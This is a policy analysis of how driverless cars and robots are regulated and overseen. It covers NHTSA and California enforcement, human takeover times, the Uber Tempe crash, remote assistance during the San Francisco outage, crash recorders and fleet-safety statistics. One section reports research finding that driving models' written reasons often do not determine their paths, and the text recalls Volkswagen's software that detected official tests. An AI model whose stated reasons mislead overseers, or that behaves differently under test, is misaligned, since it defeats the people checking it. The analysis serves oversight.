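NHTSA can compel a company to hand over documents and answer questions, including under oath through a special order. In September 2026 it used a special order to require Tesla to show that its Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, meets federal safety standards (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). NHTSA had opened an inquiry into the car only after Tesla put it into commercial service in Austin. Because manufacturers certify their own cars, passengers may already be riding in one while the regulator is still checking whether it is legal.

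The law sets civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to provide required information, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. These penalties apply to late crash reports as well as unanswered letters. If NHTSA treated 100 overdue reports as separate violations, the total would grow by almost $2.8 million a day and reach the maximum in 50 days, after which further delay would add no penalty. The maximum is about 0.14% of Tesla's 2024 revenue of almost $98 billion, whereas the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover for its main high-risk duties.

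Individuals who falsify records can face prison under criminal law, but the Cruise agreement was with the company. Its $500,000 fine matches the ordinary federal maximum for a company convicted of a felony, although courts can impose up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. Hiding information from NHTSA can cost a company far more in a different kind of case. In 2015 the Justice Department announced that General Motors had agreed to forfeit $900 million over charges that included concealing facts from the regulator. That case concerned a faulty ignition switch linked to more than 100 deaths, which helps explain the larger sum.

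The usual remedy for a defect is a recall, which is legally a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect, with a plan to fix it. Waymo owns all the cars it recalled, so it can correct their software without waiting for customers. NHTSA can order a recall, but companies usually file one themselves while the agency is asking questions.

A software recall gets a fix to every car quickly, which is an advantage over the old system. It also creates a public record of the defect and the number of cars affected. But a company can declare the problem fixed without first proving to NHTSA that the fix works. Waymo's June recall was supposed to deal with construction zones, and five months later Waymo had to file another for closed freeway lanes.

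The DMV's permit powers put the burden of proof on the company. Waymo must demonstrate effective corrective action before it may return to California's freeways, and Cruise faced a similar condition. The DMV can also act immediately when it sees an unreasonable risk, and *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) noted that a suspension has no set length. A mistaken suspension could ruin a small company before its hearing, which may be up to 21 days after the request. The milder restrictions available since 2026 reduce that danger.

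### Did permits matter more than fines?

The fines in the Cruise case were clearly trivial. The company's three penalties came to $2,112,500, about a quarter of the $8 million settlement it paid the injured woman. The CPUC's maximum of $7,500 a day would not worry any company able to run a robotaxi fleet. A common reading of the case is that losing the permit is what destroyed the company.

Losing the permit was probably the most important single cause of Cruise's end, but not the only one. The suspension stopped the cars within 22 days of the crash and led to the nationwide halt, the redundancies and the change of leadership. But General Motors kept Cruise going for another year, and when it gave up, it blamed costs and competition. A profitable robotaxi company might have survived the same suspension.

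It's also unclear how much of the suspension was for dishonesty. The DMV's first reason was the car's behaviour, and it might have suspended Cruise for that even if the company had fully described the dragging on the first morning. Other companies will disclose more readily if they expect honest reports to lead to a narrower restriction. The DMV could encourage them by stating in its orders what penalty it would have chosen had the company been open from the start.

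The ban on Waymo's freeway driving suggests that permits work, up to a point. Within days the company had also stopped freeway driving in states where California's regulator has no power, and it filed federal recalls the following week. A fine could not have stopped the cars as quickly. But the DMV had already imposed restrictions after the May incidents, and these did not prevent further ones. Permit conditions are effective only if the regulator requires strong evidence before lifting them.

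The theory doesn't help with Tesla's late reports, because carmakers need no federal permit to sell cars with driver assistance and NHTSA therefore has none to suspend. The agency would have to rely on civil penalties, court action or a settlement with reporting conditions like Cruise's. Even where a permit exists, few regulators would close a whole service because paperwork arrived late. Heavier sanctions are usually out of proportion to the breach, so information duties need fines that grow with the length of the delay and the size of the company.

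### Who noticed the breaches?

Outsiders noticed the problem in most of these cases. A different agency told the DMV about the Cruise car's second movement, journalists and a school district exposed the school-bus failures, and the highway patrol saw one of Waymo's freeway incidents. A newspaper also alerted NHTSA to the fatal Tesla crash missing from the agency's files.

Tesla's late reports are a counterexample. NHTSA found them because each report gives the date of the crash, which can be compared with the filing date. A mandated report can therefore reveal a breach, but mostly when the company fills it in honestly. It is much less useful when the company leaves something out. Cruise's first report did not mention that the car had moved again, and readers could not have guessed this from the rest of the report.

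Outsiders supplied the first clue, but company records were essential for showing how far the problem went. The video that exposed Cruise came from its own car, and the total number of Waymo's autumn freeway incidents comes from its recall report. This is a good argument for giving regulators strong powers to demand data after a tip-off, even if routine reports rarely provide the tip.

These four episodes are a small and unrepresentative sample. A robotaxi that blocks a school bus in a busy city will probably be filmed, while a fault on an empty road at night may never become known. Regulators may also resolve problems found in routine reports without publicizing them. The cases show that mandated reporting missed important failures, but we can't use them to estimate what share it misses.

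The easiest improvement would be to extend reporting beyond crashes. Cruise's settlement with NHTSA required it to report observed traffic violations, and the same condition for every driverless fleet would have covered the school bus incidents. If companies object that their software will sometimes misjudge whether a violation occurred, they could mark uncertain cases as such and attach a short video. Police and schools would still need a simple way to report what they see, because a car that failed to recognise a construction zone might not log a violation there.

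### Who has the staff to check?

NHTSA has staff who understand these systems. In its letter to Tesla, it asked about faults in database query engines, the cars' communication modules and automated searches for reportable crashes. These are the right questions, and a regulator with no technical staff would not have thought of them. NHTSA's problem is more likely to be too few staff than a lack of expertise.

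NHTSA's documents suggest, but don't prove, that a fairly small team handles most of this work. The same official reviewed the opening of the Waymo school-bus investigation and was the technical contact for Tesla's late reports. NHTSA also lost employees in the federal job cuts of 2025, including some from its automation safety office. Meanwhile, the fleets have grown. The number of cars covered by Waymo's recalls rose from 3,067 to 4,488 in less than a year.

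More reporting could worsen a staff shortage. If every hard stop produced a report, somebody would have to read them, and important ones could get lost. Software can sort reports and flag contradictions, such as a crash date months before the filing date, but it can't decide whether a company's excuse is honest. Publishing more data would help, because researchers, journalists and rival companies could do some of the checking for free.

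In Europe, a manufacturer can seek approval in one member state and then sell across the EU, so a single national authority may have to judge a driving system for all the others. That authority needs machine learning experts who can challenge the company's engineers, but it has to compete for them with employers who pay much more. Few types of driverless vehicle have gone through approval, so officials have had little practice.

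The Volkswagen emissions scandal is an uncomfortable precedent. European authorities had approved diesel cars whose software detected the official test and reduced emissions properly only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the excess emissions on ordinary roads, and American regulators made the case public in 2015. The European authorities had good test results on file, but nobody had checked thoroughly enough how the cars performed afterwards. In 2018 the EU responded by introducing more market checks and giving the Commission the power to fine manufacturers. Those reforms are useful for driverless cars too, but regulators need people with the time and skill to test them.

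### Why are there no comparable European cases?

No European authority appears to have publicly fined a company or withdrawn an approval for breaching the EU's rules on driverless vehicles. The AI Act's high-risk duties can't have led to a case either, because they don't apply yet. The UN regulation isn't in force yet, and neither is Britain's main authorisation scheme.

In September 2025 the carmaker Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7 cars through China's market regulator, because their motorway driver assistance might not recognise or handle some extreme situations. Six months earlier, three people had died in an SU7 that had been using driver assistance seconds before it crashed. Xiaomi corrected the cars with a software update, much as Waymo did. But the SU7's driver remains responsible, so the recall did not test the duties on driverless cars.

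The lack of European cases offers little reassurance, because Europe has few driverless cars and its vehicle rules require manufacturers to report crashes to authorities but don't require anyone to publish the reports. An authority could have received a worrying report, demanded a software change and closed the matter without telling the public. It could also have received no reports, either because nothing went wrong or because a manufacturer failed to send them. Approval authorities could let outsiders distinguish these possibilities by publishing each year how many vehicles were in service, how many incidents manufacturers reported and what the authority did about each one.

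## Can a human oversee a machine that acts in seconds?

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article does not bind the makers of driverless cars or, for now, those of most robots, but its list is a useful test for any law that relies on a human to keep a machine safe. People can do all five fairly well given a few minutes, but they often fail in the two or three seconds before a collision. Long practice at watching a machine that almost never fails can make them worse at overseeing it.

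### The driver who has to keep watching

A driver using Level 2 assistance has to step in when something goes wrong. Researchers measure takeover time from a warning, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total, and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

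At 130 km/h, a common motorway limit in Europe, a car covers 36 metres every second:

| Condition in the experiments | Average takeover time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent situation | 2.25 seconds | 81 metres |
| No handheld device | 2.54 seconds | 92 metres |
| All conditions | 2.72 seconds | 98 metres |
| Phone or other device in the hand | 3.61 seconds | 130 metres |

The driver has only begun to react at the end of that distance. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes another 81 metres, so a driver with an average takeover time needs about 180 metres to stop for a broken-down lorry.

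The slowest average in the collection, 19.79 seconds, comes from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Nearly all the experiments used driving simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found no agreed takeover time that fits every situation. They cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, that averaged 1.14 seconds, but the drivers were company test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

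Ordinary drivers may do worse than the table suggests. Some people need far longer than average to take over. Most of the experiments also gave drivers a warning, but a Level 2 system that has failed to detect a lorry gives none. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss concluded that anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 250 metres in seven seconds.

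Drivers become more distracted as they gain experience with automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) followed 20 drivers for a month. Those whose cars kept themselves centred in the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The sample is small, but the drivers were using real cars on their own journeys.

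Drivers who are watching the road can still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a car on a test track. It drove almost perfectly for half an hour and then failed to react to an obstacle in the lane. Twenty-one people crashed into the obstacle while looking straight at it. Neither reminders to pay attention nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented this. The drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

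That result poses a difficulty for Article 14, because it shows that a person can know a system's limits and still rely on it too much. Such overreliance also occurs in medicine. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians read scans for a torn knee ligament, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance came from automation bias. A supervising driver can override the car by braking, but often lacks the attention to do so in time. Cameras that track the driver's eyes help, but they would not have flagged the 21 people who crashed.

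### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, but Uber was still developing the system, so an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported on the crash in 2019. The car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each change wiped the record of her earlier movements, so the software could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

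The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was coming. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the operator got a warning only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down, at a personal phone according to the NTSB, and looked up about a second before the crash. The car was then about 18 metres from Herzberg, travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h), and would have needed about 20 metres to stop even if the brakes had come on at that instant.

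The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the video recordings of its operators. It had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations.

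A county prosecutor announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

### Does the blame fall on the nearest human?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had described this pattern before the crash, in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a paper she first presented in 2016 and published in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb legal and moral blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argues that accounts of both stressed the operators'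 mistakes, although the design of the controls and the automation had helped to confuse the operators.

The criminal cases in Tempe fit her argument closely. Uber chose to have one person watch alone, disabled the backup brakes and set the one-second pause, but it faced no charge. Only the operator was convicted. One practical reason is that a prosecutor can show a jury a video of somebody looking down, but it is much harder to prove that a series of engineering decisions amounted to a crime.

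The rest of the case fits Elish's argument less well. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, so the operator was not just a scapegoat. The NTSB also criticised Uber at length in its report. Uber stopped its road tests for nine months and sold its self-driving business to Aurora in 2020. Elish's argument therefore describes criminal blame in this case well, but it does not show that companies escape every consequence.

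It also suggests a weakness in Article 14. If the law requires a person who can override the system, a company can point to that person after a crash, even when nobody could have stayed alert enough to do the job. Uber would have passed a simple check for human oversight because it had a trained employee in the driver's seat with a working brake pedal.

### The helper who does not drive

Driverless taxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so the human overseer works elsewhere. Under the European Commission's rules, this remote operator may approve manoeuvres, change the route and, after an emergency stop, ask the car to move to a nearby place at no more than 6 km/h, but may not drive it.

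Remote driving is banned mostly because of delay. The rules distinguish driving functions that take milliseconds, such as braking for a hazard, from those that take seconds, such as choosing a lane. Route planning is not part of the driving task. A person on a mobile connection is too slow for the fastest functions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 for those abroad. Anyone steering from abroad would therefore lose half a second while the picture travelled out and the command travelled back. At 50 km/h the car would cover seven metres in that time, not counting the person's reaction time. The ban also makes it harder for a manufacturer to claim after a crash that somebody else was driving.

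American companies have more freedom. Seven of them answered questions from Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026) told him that its remote staff can only give advice, and that its lorries must stay safe even if nobody answers. But Tesla said in its letter that its staff may, as a last resort, take direct control and drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). That is slow enough for a person to cope with a delay, but it would still be driving, which the EU's definition rules out.

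Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Waymo called this ratio confidential in its letter, although the letter gives both numbers. There are probably slightly fewer cars per agent on the road, since some cars are always parked. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so each agent on duty supports about 340 miles of driving an hour. About half the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

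These agents wait for a car to request help, answer within seconds and return to the pool. Because they don't watch the cars between requests, they can't notice a fault that a car's own systems have missed. They also can't override the car in traffic, because the software may reject their advice. This reverses the arrangement in Article 14, since the software's decision prevails over the human's. That is probably safer when the human is looking at a slightly delayed picture from thousands of kilometres away.

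Human oversight doesn't always work. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, so human driving is an imperfect standard of comparison, but the car had behaved properly until a person intervened.

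*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, fairly uses the episode to question companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The report also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence, but this agent was in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff does not explain the mistake. It would be more useful to know how often agents give wrong answers. Waymo measures agents' accuracy and speed, and immediately decertifies any agent who makes a mistake until they have retrained. Retraining is sensible, but if the question was badly worded or the picture unclear, the agent is blamed for a fault in the system, a small example of the crumple zone Elish describes.

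In a collision, the agent's work generally starts afterwards. When a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a student in Santa Monica, California, it braked by itself. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reports.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. They drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

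This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, and the company suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made the 1,593 long stops counted that day. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

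The effects were still serious. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

On a normal day, a small team can serve a large fleet because requests arrive more or less independently, but a power cut makes them arrive together, and a queue forms. If all 829 cars asked a question in the same minute and each answer took an agent 20 seconds, 70 agents would need about four minutes to answer everyone, even if no car in any other city needed help. Meanwhile, the waiting cars would block the traffic behind them, which may lead to more questions.

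At a city hearing in March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify depending on staff in the Philippines in an emergency. The company replied that their location had made no difference. It was probably right, because an extra tenth of a second on the connection makes little difference when a car has already been waiting for minutes. The number of agents mattered much more, and the company declined to say when it would have enough staff to guarantee faster answers.

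Waymo's main technical remedy was to make its cars request human confirmation less often. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there can rely more on their own reading of a dark signal, and an alert warns staff when requests rise suddenly. Less human confirmation may well be safer in this case. It is uncertain whether the changes are enough, since San Francisco had another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026 and Mahmood sent a letter of inquiry about it, according to KQED.

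No federal standard sets how many remote agents a company needs or how quickly they must answer. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the power cut showed the need to regulate remote assistance. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff intervene. His office has announced a bill on agents' location, qualifications, connection delays and reporting. The bill should also cover staffing for surges, because a fast connection doesn't help when no agent is free to answer.

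### The worker with a stop button

A worker beside a robot has a better view than a remote agent and can stop the machine directly, but time is again the difficulty. If an industrial arm moves at two metres per second, the worker takes one second to notice a problem and hit the button, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, the arm travels about 2.3 metres, which is more than enough to hit someone standing next to it.

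At 0.25 metres per second, the same arm travels less than 30 centimetres. This is why international robot standards limit industrial robots to that speed while somebody inside the guarded area is programming them by hand. The programmer also holds an enabling switch, which lets the robot move only while it is pressed halfway. Letting go or clenching the hand in fright stops the robot, so the programmer doesn't have to make a decision in time.

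With an ordinary emergency stop button, by contrast, the machine keeps going until somebody presses it. A worker whose arm is trapped may not be able to reach it. The EU's machinery law therefore accepts the button only as a back-up to other protection.

The machine is also hard to interpret. A mobile robot that has failed to detect a worker looks the same as one that is about to stop, and by the time the difference is visible, the robot may be too close. People also trust robots more than they should. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged a fire alarm with smoke and had a robot guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half of them had just seen it navigate badly. The experiment was small, and the participants had never worked with the robot. Experienced warehouse staff may be more suspicious, but those who work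 beside a reliable robot every day have the same reason to relax as a driver whose car always keeps its lane.

### Oversight on a slower clock

One way to make the oversight duty workable is to have people set the machine's limits in advance, such as its top speed, its area and the weather it may work in, instead of expecting split-second control. They would also monitor the whole fleet and halt the service when something goes wrong. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find the AI Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without humans. Their subject is software agents, but the objection applies equally to a driverless taxi.

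The San Francisco power cut supports this approach. Only somebody looking at the whole city could see the problem, because no single car was behaving dangerously at its junction. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

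With slower oversight, though, the people watching the fleet learn that a limit was wrong only after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt, so this approach mainly protects later pedestrians. The people with the power to halt the service also work for the company that earns money from it. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo told the March hearing it had not paused at once because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. That is a reasonable concern for passengers, but a dispatcher with an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi would have weighed it differently. Regulators therefore need their own power to order a halt, as California's now have.

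The other way is to accept that the human is not in charge and hold the company responsible for the driving. British law will do this by giving the person in the driving seat immunity. If the car issues a request to take over and the person ignores it, however, they become responsible once the time allowed runs out. Existing UN rules for automated lane keeping generally give drivers at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself. That is far more than the average takeover time found in research, but not always enough for someone who has fallen asleep.

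The British rule would not have protected the Uber operator, because it covers only authorised vehicles. The car in Tempe was still being tested, and it had a person in it because nobody yet trusted the system. Drivers using Level 2 assistance also remain responsible. The reform therefore does not help the people most exposed to the problem Elish describes.

The two approaches work best together. The company should answer for everything that happens within seconds, because only its engineers can influence that. Human oversight should cover decisions that people have time to make, including whether the cars should be on the road on a given night.

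### What an inspector could test

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can see only the procedure behind human oversight, such as who has the job and what training they had, and cannot see whether they could really override the system. This is true of an inspector who only reads files. An inspector who runs tests can learn a good deal more:

| Form of oversight | A practical test | What the test would miss |
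|---|---|---|
| A driver who must take over | Ignore the warning and see whether the car stops safely | Whether owners stay alert after months of use |
| Remote advice | Check answer times in the busiest hour; cut the connection and watch the car | Situations in which the car should have asked but didn't |
| A phone line for emergency crews | Call it and time the answer | Whether the person who answers can solve the problem |
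| Power to halt a fleet | Order a drill and time it until the last car is parked | Whether managers would give the order soon enough |
| A stop button | Measure how far the robot moves after somebody presses it | Whether an injured worker could reach it |
| Trained staff with authority | Read the records and interview the staff | Whether they would use their authority against the machine |

California's 30-second limit already gives inspectors a standard for the phone line. The dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold during the power cut (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026), more than 100 times that limit.

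An inspector could also test whether remote agents give correct answers. Waymo trains its agents on recordings of real events. The inspector could add similar recordings to the ordinary queue, including one of a school bus with its lights flashing, and count the mistakes. The agents would not know which requests were tests, so the result would reflect their normal attention. The inspector could also simulate a surge by sending a few hundred recorded requests within a minute. Yearly average answer times would reveal little about how agents handle surges, because the hours when a fleet most needs human help are too rare to affect the average much.

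## Can records show why the machine acted as it did, and whether it is safe?

Records from a driverless car can usually show what it did in the seconds before a crash, but they are much weaker evidence of why a neural network produced that action. One car's records also can't establish whether a whole fleet is safe, which requires crash rates over many millions of miles.

### One late stop in three records

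Suppose a driverless taxi travelling at 54 km/h brakes too late for a pedestrian crossing in plain view, hits her and then runs into a parked van. The taxi carries an event data recorder, a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) and the company's own sensor log.

Nearly all new American cars have a crash recorder, called an event data recorder. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), it stores the car's speed, the throttle position and whether the brake was on, but it doesn't have to store the steering or how hard the car braked. The federal definition, which CustomsMobile reprints, leaves out audio and video. For now, a recorder needs to keep only the last five seconds before a crash, at two samples a second, so the taxi covers 7.5 metres between samples. NHTSA found that five seconds is often too short for crashes at junctions, so it will require 20 seconds at ten samples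 a second. After manufacturers objected to the original date of September 2027, it agreed to phase this in between September 2028 and September 2031.

In this crash, the recorder would show the brake coming on about a second before the car hit the van, but it would not mark when the car hit the pedestrian. If the car had not hit the van, the recorder might have stored nothing, since hitting a person may not trigger it.

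The DSSAD shows who was driving. Under the EU's rules, its log would time the emergency manoeuvre and the collision only to within a second, during which the taxi travels 15 metres. The log would contain no pictures. The UN rules may require more. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that a March 2026 proposal called for mandatory camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, and that negotiators changed the recording specifications again before adopting the rules in June. Images would show that the pedestrian was in plain view, but not how the software had classified her.

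Investigators need the company's log for that. A full log holds the camera, radar and laser data, the objects the software detected, the movements it predicted for them, the path it planned and the commands it sent to the brakes. In this case, the log might show that the software detected the pedestrian 3.5 seconds before impact but classified her as a signpost for almost three seconds. Investigators of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe found a similar series of mistakes in that car's data.

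The log might contain the network's scores, such as 70% for a signpost and 20% for a pedestrian, but it wouldn't show why the network classified this woman as a signpost. The scores come from calculations with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell what an individual number means by looking at it.

### Which part failed?

How much investigators can learn depends on how the company built the software. A modular system has separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path, and each part passes a readable result to the next. If the detector mislabelled an object as a signpost, the planner worked correctly from bad information and the fault is in the detector.

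An end-to-end system learns to go directly from sensor data to a path. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) explain in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that this design prevents errors from building up from one part to the next and makes the whole system easier to optimise. But there may be only long lists of numbers between the sensor data and the path, so nobody can identify the step where the system mistook a pedestrian for a signpost. Some end-to-end systems also produce a map of detected objects, which helps, but the path may not depend on that map.

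Investigators can learn more about either design by replaying the crash in simulation. They feed the recorded sensor data into the same software version and check that the car brakes late again. Then they change one thing at a time. If the car brakes in time once they remove the glare of a low sun from the images, the glare affected the braking. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for driving models, similarly defines an object as a cause of the car's behaviour if the car's speed, acceleration or heading would have been different without it.

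Replay works only if the company has kept the exact software version and the complete sensor data. Once the replayed car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recording no longer matches what its cameras would have seen, and the simulator has to generate the rest. Editing the images is also difficult. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed objects from recorded driving scenes to see how models would react. The researchers also had to erase the objects' shadows and reflections, and they discarded edits that left traces, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights.

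Replay doesn't explain how the network works inside, but an authority rarely needs to know that. The authority can prove that the car should have stopped by showing that the pedestrian was visible and that the software had time to react.

### Do a car's written reasons match the real ones?

Some recent driving systems use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and generates a short text explanation, such as "slow down for the pedestrian on the crossing", before it generates a path. This text is good evidence of why the vehicle acted as it did only if it influences the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that the text may merely explain the action after the fact.

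Song and colleagues tested this on models they had trained themselves. Partway through a model's output, they replaced its stated decision with an incompatible one from a different scene and let the model continue. The planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100. A model trained without camera images or written reasoning scored 92.92, but one that had both and lacked the car's own speed, recent movements and navigation goal scored only 54.56. The models had apparently learned to continue whatever the car was already doing. This works most of the time, so a good average score can hide the problem.

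Manalu and colleagues tested four models that other teams had released. They rewrote each model's reasoning so that it meant something else, for example "nudge right" instead of "nudge left", and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a mere paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. For three models, they also checked whether the direction stated in the original text matched the side on which the path ended:

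| Model | Effect of changing the text's meaning (blanking the cameras = 100%) | Path matched the stated direction |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.5–10% | 253 of 276 scenes |
| ORION | At most 4% | Too few scenes to judge |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 2–15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 14–19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's text could easily mislead an investigator. The text nearly always matched AutoVLA's path, but changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. The same inputs, including a driving instruction, probably produced both, so a text can agree with what the car did without being the reason for it.

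The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance at stating their direction. The test may slightly understate their accuracy, because a car that nudges right on a road that bends left still ends up on the left. But the typical endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's paths differed by only one centimetre between texts that stated "left" and texts that stated "right".

Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning and saw no change in its path, but they did this in only one scene. The larger test, in which the path changed somewhat, is better evidence. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a model answered questions about causes and how accurately it planned a path, though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

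Training can improve a model's stated reasoning a little. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples and found that better paths did not reliably come with better reasoning. They then rewarded a model for reasoning that fitted the scene, its own earlier steps and the final path. This improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over the best existing method and by 18% over training for path accuracy. However, the measure checks only for consistency, and they acknowledge that a fully consistent model may still compute its path in a way its reasoning does not describe.

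All these tests used research models, and the software in commercial taxis may behave differently. Still, a company that offers written reasons as evidence should have to show that changing the text changes the vehicle's path. Without that proof, an authority should treat the text as a lead to check by replay.

### How many miles would prove that a fleet is safe?

A full explanation of one crash would leave open whether the fleet is safer than human drivers. The obvious way to find out is to count deaths. Let F be the human death rate per mile, and assume that deaths occur independently and at a constant rate. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−Fn). To conclude with confidence C that the cars are safer, that chance must be no higher than 1 − C. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

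n = −ln(1 − C)/F

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. NHTSA cites nearly 41,000 deaths on American roads in 2023, and Waymo gives the country's total mileage for 2022 as 3.2 trillion. Together these figures give a rate of roughly 1.28 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing −ln(0.05) by that rate gives an n of about 234 million miles. If the rate has since fallen to 1.1, n rises to 272 million, because it takes more miles to show that a car beats a lower death rate.

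A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering 234 million miles without a death. A single death, even one that another driver caused, would raise the required distance to about 370 million miles.

### What Waymo's injury figures show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is more than 234 million, but Waymo considers it too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. The company doesn't publish deaths as a separate category, and the formula above assumes there were none. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes motorways and country roads.

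Injuries are a much better measure because they are far more common:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over 271.3 million miles, these rates amount to about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 at the benchmark rate. Chance could plausibly move the 182 up or down by about 26, far less than the gap of 841. At the national death rate, human driving over the same distance would have led to only three or four deaths, so one death more or less could change a conclusion about deaths.

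Waymo compares its crash rate with that of everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, excluding freeways. It takes its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA, counts them regardless of fault, and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and official mileage data, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Many human crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo also raises the human injury figure on the assumption that 32% go unreported.

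That last correction makes little difference, even if it favors Waymo. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison, which uses no such correction, also shows an 82% reduction.

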